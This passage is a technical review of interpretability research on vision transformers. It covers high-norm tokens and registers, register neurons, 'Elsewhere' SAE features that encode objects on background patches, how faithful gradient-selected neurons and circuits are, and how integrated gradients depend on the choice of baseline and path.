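Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found clear signs of this in large vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms (vector lengths) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had norms above 150 and were typically about ten times as long as the rest. These long tokens tended to occur in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training.

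Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict a patch's position in the grid and reconstruct its pixels from its token alone. The models predicted the position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens. They also reconstructed the pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens.

High-norm tokens were much better than ordinary ones for identifying the subject of the whole image. On a collection of car photographs, a classifier given one randomly chosen ordinary token identified the car model correctly 10.8% of the time, compared with 85.2% when given one high-norm token. For bird species the figures were 18.6% and 84.9%, though on ImageNet the gap was only three percentage points. A token from a patch of plain background could therefore be more useful for identifying the car than a typical token from elsewhere in the picture, including the car itself. The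 test shows that these tokens contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store information about the whole image. They therefore trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, which the network can use for storage instead. Like the class token, the registers start from learned values, but the network discards them at the output.

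With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three types of model tested. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or changed slightly. The benefit was larger for a method that finds objects from a network's features without labels. Its success rate on one collection of photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

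#### Results across architectures

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments and extended them to other models. Within the DINOv2 family, Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, which learns from class labels, so size alone does not explain them. They treated the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers and trained classifiers on single tokens to name the ImageNet class:

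| Model | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The small DINOv2 model has no true outliers, so its top 2% of tokens by norm are nearly ordinary, and the gap between them and the other tokens is small, as expected. Swin and PVT process the image in stages and limit attention across it. In PVT, the high-norm tokens were worse for classification, but their position could be predicted from them perfectly. The claim that high-norm tokens store object information is therefore well supported for standard vision transformers, but not for every design.

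Baxevanakis and colleagues also corrected an assumption in the earlier work by showing that a patch can receive a large share of the class token's attention without having a high norm, as happened in the large DINOv2 model. Checking norms can therefore miss some background patches with unusual roles.

Results from Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, seem to contradict this account. They trained SAEs on the highest-norm tokens of DINOv2 and found features that mostly matched texture and background. Ablating the five most active features changed the network's representation by 0.31%, compared with 48% for features from register tokens.

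However, this analysis used layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, where the other two groups found no true outliers, so it describes the longest tokens in a model without them. The figure for registers is also hard to interpret, because ablating the five least active features had almost the same effect (47%).

### The neurons behind the high norms

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a few MLP neurons. In the base version of OpenCLIP, high-norm tokens first appeared after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active on these tokens across 1,000 images. Jiang and colleagues called these register neurons and found others in earlier layers by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions.

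They then edited the neurons' activations while the network was running. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Editing random neurons had little effect.

The same edit can move the high norms out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added an empty token to a network trained without registers and moved the register neurons' activations to it. The patches no longer had high norms, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was unchanged. When they instead set the register neurons to zero, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network therefore needs these activations, but not on any particular patch.

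An ablation test used to choose important neurons would rank the register neurons highly, and their strongest activations would fall on sky, walls and other plain areas. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these neurons have a role that does not depend on any image feature, so it cannot be found by comparing their activations with image content. A researcher who looked only at those plain patches could instead conclude that the classifier depends on the background.

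Moving a high norm onto a patch also erases the information in that patch's token. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes another object's name on it. This attack succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% of the time after Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing. Covering the writing in the photograph worked equally well.

#### The route through the class token

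The register neurons explain the high norms but not how object information reaches the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) found one way this happens. They studied background patches in the large DINOv2 model that received more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any object patch did.

Around layers 13 to 15, these patches began to attend unusually strongly to the class token, with weights reaching 0.40. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. The class token gathers information from the whole image, including the object, so background tokens that attend to it can acquire object information.

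To test whether this reading caused the later changes, Ma and colleagues capped the attention that patches could give to the class token and shared the excess among the other tokens. Tighter caps produced smaller norms. Blocking attention to the class token completely cut the average norm of the affected patches from 523 to 124 and reduced the class token's attention to them by about 60%. The norms of ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49. This is good evidence that reading the class token is one cause, but there must be others, because the affected patches' average norm was still more than twice the ordinary level.

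### Object information without high norms

Removing the high norms does not make every token represent its own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch token with the class token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, it did in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. For a ResNet, which has no class token, they used the average activation instead, and the figure was 68.4%.

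Shi and colleagues then blanked out the most similar patches in the input image and classified it again. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half the patches gone, and in some cases it rose slightly. When they blanked out the least similar patches instead, accuracy fell by up to 60%. The tokens that most resembled the network's summary of the image therefore came from pixels that were not needed to classify it. Presumably, attention had brought the information to those tokens from the object. Blanking pixels differs from removing tokens, though, because the network can store the same information in whichever patches remain.

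They also limited attention to small windows of neighbouring patches, which makes it harder for information to travel. In a small vision transformer, the share of images in which the most similar patch was on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so long-range attention does help classification.

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, directly measured how much a token depends on its surroundings. They ran DINOv2 on a whole photograph and on a crop of it whose edges followed the patch boundaries, so that each patch in the crop had the same pixels in both runs. In the small model without registers, background tokens far from any object differed between the two runs by an average cosine distance of 0.22 in a middle layer (0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular).

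Cropping also changes a patch's position in the grid, which accounts for some of this. Tokens beside objects moved more, but in the two models without registers the difference vanished when Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same position in the image. In the two models with registers, background near objects still moved 8% and 20% more than distant background, though this difference faded towards the last layer. Some of the patches near objects may also contain a small part of the object. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that tokens depend on more than their own pixels, but weaker evidence that nearby objects are the reason.

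### "Elsewhere" features

The clearest examples of object information on background patches come from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), in which Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the tokens of a base-size DINOv2 model with four registers. The SAE has 32,000 features, about eight of which are active for each token, and it reproduces more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the directions close to the data and makes them more consistent between training runs.

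They ranked the features for each ImageNet class with a linear classifier that reads the network's activations. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ is its direction and $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$, the importance score is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_k]\,(d_k \cdot w_c)$$

The average $\mathbb{E}[z_k]$ runs over tokens and images. The second factor is the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature, so the formula is an averaged form of gradient times activation. Because the classifier is linear, saturation cannot distort this ranking.

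Across a wide range of classes, the top few features usually included one that Fel and colleagues called an "Elsewhere" feature. For rabbits, foxes and cats, such a feature was among the three most important. It was active across much of the image but not on the animal, and when the researchers removed the animal, it stopped firing on the background. Someone who saw only its activation map would probably mistake it for a background detector.

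Fel and colleagues used a masking method called RISE to locate the pixels that the feature depended on:

1. They hid random parts of the photograph.
2. They ran DINOv2 and the SAE on the masked photograph and recorded the feature's activation.
3. They repeated this for a total of 8,000 forward passes.
4. For each location, they averaged the activations over all the masks that left that location visible.

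In symbols, the score for location $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m)\,\big|\,m_i = 1\big]$$

where $f$ gives the feature's activation, $x$ is the photograph and $m$ is a random mask with 1 for visible locations and 0 for hidden ones. If a feature needs the rabbit, its activation is higher on average when the rabbit is visible, so the rabbit gets the highest scores.

The highest scores fell on the animal, although the feature fired around it. Masking is unlikely to explain why the animal stood out. Masked photographs are unusual images, which could affect any feature, but every location's score comes from the same kind of masked image. The evidence is limited because Fel and colleagues illustrated the pattern with a few classes and did not report how many of the 1,000 classes have such a feature.

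An Elsewhere feature's activation depends on whether the object is present, so the feature is not a suppressor. Its high importance score may be entirely correct, and it would be a mistake to call the feature background. Fel and colleagues note that the classifier averages the patch tokens, so evidence for a class counts equally wherever it appears in the image. They suggest that spreading this evidence out helps the network when the object is partly hidden, but they did not test this.

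The model had registers, so registers do not prevent such features. Hundreds of other features fired only on the register tokens, and those that were examined tracked properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur.

### Tracing a feature back to pixels

Masking takes thousands of runs for one feature on one image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, proposed a method that takes less compute, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It uses an attribution method to score the input patches by their contribution to a feature's activation at one token. The result is a map of the patches that drive the feature, which they call its effective receptive field.

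In one example from CLIP, a feature named "Despair" was most active on an empty stretch of floor. CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fired only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face, which can't be inferred from the patch of floor alone.

Han and colleagues checked such maps with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original one at a time in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. In every layer tested, CaFE's order restored the activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature had been most active. The improvement was modest for features that fire on their own subject.

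The result depended on the attribution method. AttnLRP, which changes the rules of the backward pass to suit attention layers, performed best, ahead of integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Errors in the attribution method can therefore carry over to CaFE's maps. The partly filled images in the test are also far from ordinary photographs, so CaFE's maps are best treated as candidates for a direct masking test.

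#### How common the mismatch is

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer of CLIP by eye, looking for features that were most active away from the patches that drove them. Such features were rare before layer 9, and all of those fired on the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements were subjective.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested features automatically. They took two crops of the same photograph, one shifted by a single patch in each direction, and measured how far each feature's activation moved within the area the crops shared. Most features stayed on the same content, but between 15% and 32% of features in three CLIP models moved unpredictably. These fired mainly on high-norm tokens, which also jumped to new places. Someone labelling these features from their most active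 patches could choose a different label after a shift of one patch.

The mismatch also varies between models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored how often features fired on the patches containing their subject, with each of three image encoders supplying input to the same language model. DINOv2 scored 0.927, I-JEPA 0.702 and CLIP 0.201. CLIP probably scored lower than DINOv2 because its training rewards only a match between the whole image and its caption, whereas DINOv2's training also rewards token representations that describe their own patches. The exceptions can matter even in DINOv2, where Elsewhere features rank among the most important for a class.

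### Labelling a neuron that fires on background

Suppose attribution selects a neuron in a dog classifier, and the neuron activates most strongly on the lawn. It could be a grass detector, a register neuron or a neuron that carries information about the dog, and its activation map might look much the same in each case. Activation maps alone cannot show that a selected neuron is a background neuron. Attribution heatmaps need similar care. *LeGrad* reports that every method it tested on the image encoder SigLIP marked the same background regions regardless of the input.

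Covering parts of the photograph can distinguish these cases. If the neuron detects grass, covering the lawn should switch it off and covering the dog should make little difference. If it works like an Elsewhere feature, covering only the dog should switch it off. A register neuron would probably stay active in both cases, but its activation would move to another plain patch, so the test should record the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image. A plain grey cover may itself attract a high-norm token, so it is worth repeating the test with a different filling.

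Attention can also carry information from the lawn to the dog's tokens, so a neuron that is active on the dog may depend on the lawn.

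## How well neurons chosen by gradient perform under intervention

A gradient score estimates the effect of changing a neuron, so researchers can check it by making the change. The chosen neurons may fail to account for the model's prediction, or they may respond to something other than the object. Evidence for one problem is not evidence for the other, because a neuron that responds to the background may strongly affect the prediction, while one that responds to the object may have no effect on it.

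### Keeping or removing the chosen neurons

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits, subsets of a network's parts that account for a behaviour. They compared neurons chosen by gradient with random ones in three vision transformers: a ViT trained on class labels, DINOv2 and CLIP.

Their residual replacement model is a simplified stand-in for the network. Its nodes are SAE features of the residual stream, the running total that each token carries from layer to layer. Each node's activation is an average over all tokens, and edges connect nodes in neighbouring layers. The model leaves out the details of attention because including them would make the circuits too large to read. For comparison, they also built circuits from raw neurons, which in this case are the coordinates of the token vectors.

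The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the data set. The three factors measure how strongly the class score responds to $d$, how strongly $d$ responds to $u$, and how far $u$ is from its usual value. The simplest selection rule adds up the scores of all the edges leaving a node and keeps the $k$ nodes with the highest totals in each layer. By the chain rule, this is attribution patching with the median as the replacement value. The "vanilla gradient" in this study therefore already includes a change in activation, and the study does not test the raw gradient.

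To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues kept only the circuit $C$ and compared the result with the full model $G$ and an empty circuit $\varnothing$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the whole class score. The researchers also ran the opposite test, setting only the circuit's nodes to their medians and measuring how much of the score disappeared. Both results are averages over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Each value was limited to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that overshoots the full score still scores 1.

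| Nodes | Selection | Restored when kept: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | Lost when removed: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Random | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Neurons | Gradient | 23.0% | 25.8% | 29.2% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 97.1% |
| Neurons | Gradient, by edges | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| Neurons | Corrected gradient, by edges | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
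| SAE features | Random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| SAE features | Gradient | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SAE features | Gradient, by edges | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| SAE features | Corrected gradient, by edges | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the ViT, gradient-chosen neurons restored 23.0% of the class score, slightly less than random neurons did. They beat random neurons by only one percentage point in DINOv2 and four in CLIP. These results are the clearest evidence of poor selection among these studies.

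In the removal test, however, removing the gradient-chosen neurons from the ViT reduced the class score by 95.2%, compared with 81.0% for random neurons. The network needed the gradient-chosen neurons, but they were not enough to produce the prediction by themselves. For example, suppose that the output is the product of two neurons, $F = ab$, with $a = b = 1$ and a replacement value of zero for each. Removing $a$ reduces the output to zero, but so does keeping only $a$. A prediction that depends on many neurons at once would produce a similar pattern. The removal test also can't show a large advantage for a good method over random selection, because removing random neurons already eliminated most of the score.

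Both the gradient and the use of neurons as units contribute to the weak neuron circuits. The same uncorrected gradients worked much better with SAE features. In the ViT, circuits of gradient-chosen features restored 64.9% of the score, more than twice as much as random features. Correcting the gradient also helped. LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some paths in the backward pass, raised the share of the score restored by neuron circuits in the ViT from 26.3% to 61.4%.

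The correction raised the figure for neurons in CLIP only slightly, from 30.2% to 32.4%, but raised it from 52.2% to 82.3% for SAE features in the same model. Better gradients were therefore not enough to make neuron circuits faithful in every model.

Selecting nodes by their edges helped less. This method starts at the last layer and works backwards, scoring each node only by its edges to nodes already in the circuit. It added 9.3 percentage points for features in the ViT and 0.9 to 3.3 points for neurons.

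A circuit can restore the class score without following the network's own steps, so Kim and colleagues also ablated the circuit's nodes in one layer and measured how much the activation of its later nodes fell. They ran this test only on SAE features, whose activations are never negative. In the ViT, the average drop was 35.6% for random circuits, 46.9% for the simplest gradient rule and 54.5% for the full method. Even in the most faithful circuits, the later nodes kept about 45% of their activation on average.

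These results apply to coordinates of the residual stream, averaged over the whole image. They may not hold for neurons inside a transformer's MLPs or for the channels of a convolutional network.

### Exciting the chosen neurons

Yamauchi and colleagues used a system called TEXTER to pick six units for each prediction of a convolutional network. They then checked whether an artificial image that excited all six units got the original label, rather than removing the units or keeping them in isolation. The generator adjusts the image over 512 steps while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency fixed, which makes the result look more like a photograph.

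Raw neurons did better than SAE features in ResNet-50 but far worse in the ViT, and the other networks tested showed the same pattern. The success rate was 92% for raw neurons and 80% for SAE features in ResNet-18, 79% and 48% in a ResNet-50 trained without labels, and 8% and 89% in a transformer trained without labels. The test used 1,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

The poor results for transformer neurons agree with those of Kim and colleagues, but they don't show that integrated gradients chose the wrong neurons. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the generator may excite it with something that has nothing to do with the original photograph. The generated image would then be misleading even if the neuron did contribute to the prediction.

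TEXTER also does not show which selection rule is best, because Yamauchi and colleagues did not compare integrated gradients with the raw gradient or with random neurons. Integrated gradients may have performed no differently from gradient times activation, because the chosen units lie just before the classification head. If that head is linear, as in a ResNet, the two methods give the same scores when integration starts from zero. In that case, the raw gradient would choose the same six neurons for every photograph of a class.

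In a separate test, Yamauchi and colleagues used another model to find the region of the original photograph that matched each of TEXTER's phrases, then added the best-matching regions to a blank image and tracked the class score. TEXTER's phrases scored 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.48 for phrases drawn at random from the same list. The gap was wider for the ResNet-50 trained without labels, at 0.55 against 0.51. The comparison is demanding because the random phrases were already plausible descriptions of the class, but it tests the choice of phrases more than the choice of neurons.

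### Sensitivity and activation

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, compared selection by sensitivity alone with selection by sensitivity and activation together. They used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, on photographs of birds. The output they explained was the activation of a single SAE feature of the class token in the last layer, rather than a class score. They asked which SAE features of the patch tokens, one layer earlier, supported that activation.

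Their method, RecSAEI, first computes the gradient $g_p$ of the target feature with respect to each patch token $p$. It keeps the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient size. If $w_k$ is the direction of patch feature $k$, the target's sensitivity to that feature at patch $p$ is

$$q_{p,k} = g_p^\top w_k$$

and the feature's score is

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\, q_{p,k} \right|$$

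where $z_{p,k}$ is its activation. This is gradient times activation, with absolute values to stop positive and negative effects in different patches from cancelling.

When Gu and colleagues instead selected 128 features by sensitivity alone, 96.0% of them were inactive in every selected patch. These features are like neuron $c$ in the three-neuron network, which had the largest slope but contributed nothing. The figure is less surprising given that, on average, only 32 of the SAE's 16,384 features are active in each patch, so any ranking that ignores activation will consist mostly of inactive features.

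Inactive features can still affect the target if someone switches them on. To test this, Gu and colleagues combined the directions of the selected features, pushed the patch tokens along the result and measured the change in the target. With weak pushes, the features chosen by sensitivity alone changed the target slightly more. With stronger pushes, their effect levelled off sooner, and they disturbed other class-token features more. This disadvantage grew with the number of features selected, although with very few, sensitivity alone did slightly better.

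The activation-weighted ranking found features that affect the target. Steering the top-ranked features changed the target's activation by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked ones. Top-ranked features tend to be very active, so steering them also changed the patch tokens more. After adjusting for the size of that change, the effect was still 1.94% for the top-ranked features, compared with 0.20% for random active ones.

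The raw gradient is a poor way to select SAE features that contribute to the current image, and multiplying it by activation largely fixes this. The comparison did not include raw neurons. Most of them have some activation on every image, so selecting them by gradient alone would pick fewer that are completely inactive.

### Steering along the raw gradient

Gu and colleagues also tested the gradient as a direction in which to push the activations. They compared pushing each selected patch token along its raw gradient $g_p$ with pushing it along a combination of SAE directions:

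$$v_p = \sum_{k \in S} q_{p,k}\, w_k$$

$S$ is the set of selected features. The second direction comes from the same gradient but uses only directions the SAE learned from real activations. Both pushes had the same total size and were applied to the same patches.

After the last layer, a decoder turned the altered patch tokens back into a picture, and DINOv3 processed that picture. This gives two measurements of the target feature, one inside the network and one from the decoded picture. The table compares the raw gradient with a combination of 128 SAE features. Strength is the size of the push relative to the combined size of all the patch tokens.

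| Strength | Direction | Change in patch tokens after the last layer | Target change inside the network | Target change after the round trip | Change in the picture (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Raw gradient | 4,164 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01 | SAE features | 419 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 0.000033 |
| 0.03 | Raw gradient | 16,025 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.03 | SAE features | 1,457 | 91.1 | 31.9 | 0.00028 |

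Inside the network, the raw gradient was about four times as effective as the SAE direction at raising the target. This is expected, because for small changes no other direction raises the target faster. But at the lower strength, a single transformer layer amplified the change along the gradient about 30 times, compared with three times for the SAE direction. At the higher strength, the picture broke down and the target feature was less active than before.

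These results fit the off-manifold explanation. The raw gradient may include directions in which real activations rarely vary, and the SAE would filter many of them out. But Gu and colleagues did not measure how much of either direction lay off the manifold. The decoder could also be a cause, because it learned to produce images from ordinary patch tokens and may fail on unusual ones even when the rest of the network can use them.

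The SAE direction was also more selective, changing the target more relative to other features. When Gu and colleagues compared directions at strengths that changed the target by similar amounts, this advantage appeared only with more than about 32 features. They also tried replacing gradients with the average difference between images with high and low target activation, but pushing along that difference barely changed the target.

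### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The images that most activate a feature show what it detects, but changing the feature may affect something else. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared what features detect with what changing them affects in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area.

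The SAE features did well by the usual measures of detection, and most were informative about only one concept. Each concept was spread across several features, and it generally took about ten to predict one as accurately as possible. Steering the feature most strongly correlated with a concept often changed several concepts at once, even though the effects of different features barely interacted. For example, steering a feature that responds only to sentiment may also change the tense.

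Mueller and colleagues studied text and chose their features by correlation, not gradient. Their result still matters for gradient selection because a gradient score estimates a unit's effect on one chosen output and doesn't measure its effects elsewhere. Editing a unit because of its gradient score and label could therefore change more than either suggests.

For images, Gu and colleagues found that steering a single patch feature gave only loose control over that feature. They raised or lowered its activation, decoded the picture and ran DINOv3 on it again. The feature moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Class-token features, which they steered through many patch features at once, moved as intended 87.0% of the time. Errors in the SAE and the decoder probably account for some of the failures.

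The altered pictures can still help to identify what a feature controls. One feature was active on birds with pale tails, but the photographs did not show whether it tracked the tail's colour, the tail's position or the bird being in flight. Raising the activation turned the tail white, which suggested that it tracked colour. Gu and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which of two photographs would activate a feature more. Adding altered pictures to the examples of high and low activation they gave it improved its accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and reduced it by 0.7 points in the other.

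Neurons chosen by gradient can control a model's output. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* ranked a language model's neurons by the gradient multiplied by the difference in activation between two prompts. Copying scaled versions of these differences into one prompt switched the model towards the other prompt's answer in 75% of runs, with as few as five neurons from the later layers. The post also describes a neuron that favoured names over generic words only within a narrow range of activations. Ablating the neuron or greatly changing its activation in either direction sharply weakened that preference, so its gradient would poorly predict the effect of a large change.

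### Object and background among the chosen units

The evidence that gradient attribution selects neurons poorly comes from measured interventions. Kim and colleagues used 1,500 photographs, and Gu and colleagues used 128 target features with five photographs each. The evidence that it selects background features is much thinner, consisting of individual examples. The main results of the Kim, Yamauchi and Gu studies do not include a count of how many chosen units represent the object and how many represent the background.

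In TEXTER's goldfish example, the phrases for two of the ResNets described bright orange colouring, while those for a transformer trained without labels included "glass aquarium". The transformer may have relied on the aquarium, but the phrase could also have come from the translation into text. Yamauchi and colleagues asked language models to suggest phrases about both the object and its surroundings, so background phrases were always available.

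For a photograph that a classifier labelled "person", TEXTER's phrases were about hair and facial expression. An earlier method that used all of the classifier's features returned phrases about a car's shape, dashboard and steering wheel. In this case, selecting neurons by integrated gradients moved the explanation from the background to the object.

Another classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, and TEXTER returned phrases about slender antennae and body segments. Yamauchi and colleagues concluded that the classifier had mistaken twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. If so, the selected neurons correctly reflected the classifier's mistake. Covering the twigs would have tested this explanation.

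Kim and colleagues tested a similar case by intervention. They examined seven ImageNet classes for which classifiers were known to rely on things that tend to accompany the object, such as the graffiti often found on freight cars. For each class, they traced a circuit with three features per layer from a single photograph and looked for the misleading feature. The freight-car circuit contained features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

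They then ablated the misleading feature and measured how well the classifier's scores separated photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading cue. This measure, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for a method that analyses the whole training set of each class. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. The features' high scores were therefore correct, because the classifier did rely on them. The researchers chose classes with known problems and picked out the misleading features by hand, so this doesn't show how often gradient selection finds such features. In their example of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained only features for green, round shapes and the apple itself.

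Gu and colleagues give the example closest to background selection. The same patch feature ranked first for all three bird features they broke down in detail, and it was more active on the background than on the bird. They identified it as an "Elsewhere" feature, which fires around an object when the object is present. For one target, it scored 79.1, more than three times as high as the next feature. Changing it everywhere it was active altered almost the whole picture.

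If this identification is right, the feature carries information about the bird and only looks like a background feature. Gu and colleagues based the identification on activation maps and altered pictures. In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues had removed the animal to see whether a feature switched off, but Gu and colleagues did not run a similar check by covering the bird. Their test with GPT-5.6-Terra cannot help here because they had excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background.

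The feature's first place also depends on the score measuring activation from zero. By sensitivity alone it ranked third for that target, but its average activation of about 340 was the highest among the top eight features. Kim and colleagues instead measured activation as the difference from a feature's median, so a feature about equally active in most photographs would score close to zero under their method.

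## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients depend on a baseline, as did Gu and colleagues' score, which measured activation from zero. Integrated gradients also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. The method's mathematical guarantees hold for any baseline and path, so a user cannot rely on them to choose either one.

### What the guarantee covers

The main guarantee, called completeness, is that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It does not determine how much each pixel gets. Wang and colleagues list further requirements, such as a score of zero for any input the model does not depend on, but warn that meeting all of them does not guarantee a useful explanation.

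For any path $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\Phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt$$

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the input. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that the baseline determines the total to be explained, while the path only divides that total among the pixels. Their example is $F = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight path gives each pixel 1/2. If $x_1$ rises first, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero because $x_2$ is still zero, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1. If $x_1$ were an object pixel and $x_2$ a background pixel, this path would attribute the whole total to the background.

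The path matters only when pixels interact in their effect on the output. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every path gives the same scores, and only a different baseline can change them.

### Black pixels and zero activations

Suppose a classifier detects black cats in pictures of two pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Pixel 1 is on the cat and pixel 2 is on the wall behind it, and the class score is

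$$F = (1 - x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$$

For a black cat against a white wall, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the score is 1.1. Integrated gradients give these results:

| Baseline | Cat pixel | Wall pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a black baseline, the cat's pixel gets zero attribution because it is already at the baseline value. All three rows satisfy completeness. A white baseline fixes the problem for black cats but creates it for white ones. Kavak and Wachinger saw the black-baseline problem in photographs of dark objects, such as a ski mask.

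For hidden neurons the usual baseline is zero. A single neuron is often at zero, but perhaps no photograph sets a whole layer to zero. Suppose $F = a + \min(b, 2)$, where $a$ responds to the object and $b$ responds to the background, and $b$ is at least 2 in every photograph. The background neuron then never contributes to the difference in $F$ between two photographs. But if $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the object neuron a score of 1 and the background neuron a score of 2. If the baseline is instead the activations from another photograph, say $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, the scores are 1 and 0.

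A zero baseline suits the question of which neurons a network can do without. In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) used a related score to prune neurons. They shrank each neuron's incoming weights towards zero in small steps, and at each step added the size of the gradient times the size of the weights to the neuron's score. They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons from a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, which was 93.5% accurate before pruning.

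With 85% of the parameters removed and no retraining, choosing neurons by the plain gradient gave 28.3% accuracy, multiplying the gradient by the weights gave 90.3%, and the integrated version gave 92.8%. With 90% removed, the first two methods fell to chance (10%), while the integrated version kept 85.4%. Some neurons had small gradients at their full weights that rose sharply as the weights shrank, which a single gradient could not have shown.

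### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, replace the single baseline with real images drawn at random from a data set:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a random image and $t$ is a random point on the line from it to the input. Few images are black at every position where the input is black, so dark objects can now receive credit. If both pixels in the cat example have an average brightness of 0.5 across the data set, the cat pixel scores 0.5 and the wall pixel 0.05, which is the right ratio.

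Using the average as the baseline does not remove the background from the explanation. A photograph of a dog on a lawn differs from most other photographs in the lawn as well as the dog, so the lawn's pixels still receive a score wherever their gradient is nonzero. Suppressors can still receive a score too. For a linear classifier, the score is the weight multiplied by the pixel's difference from its average, and a suppressor has a nonzero weight.

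### Paths that avoid steep slopes

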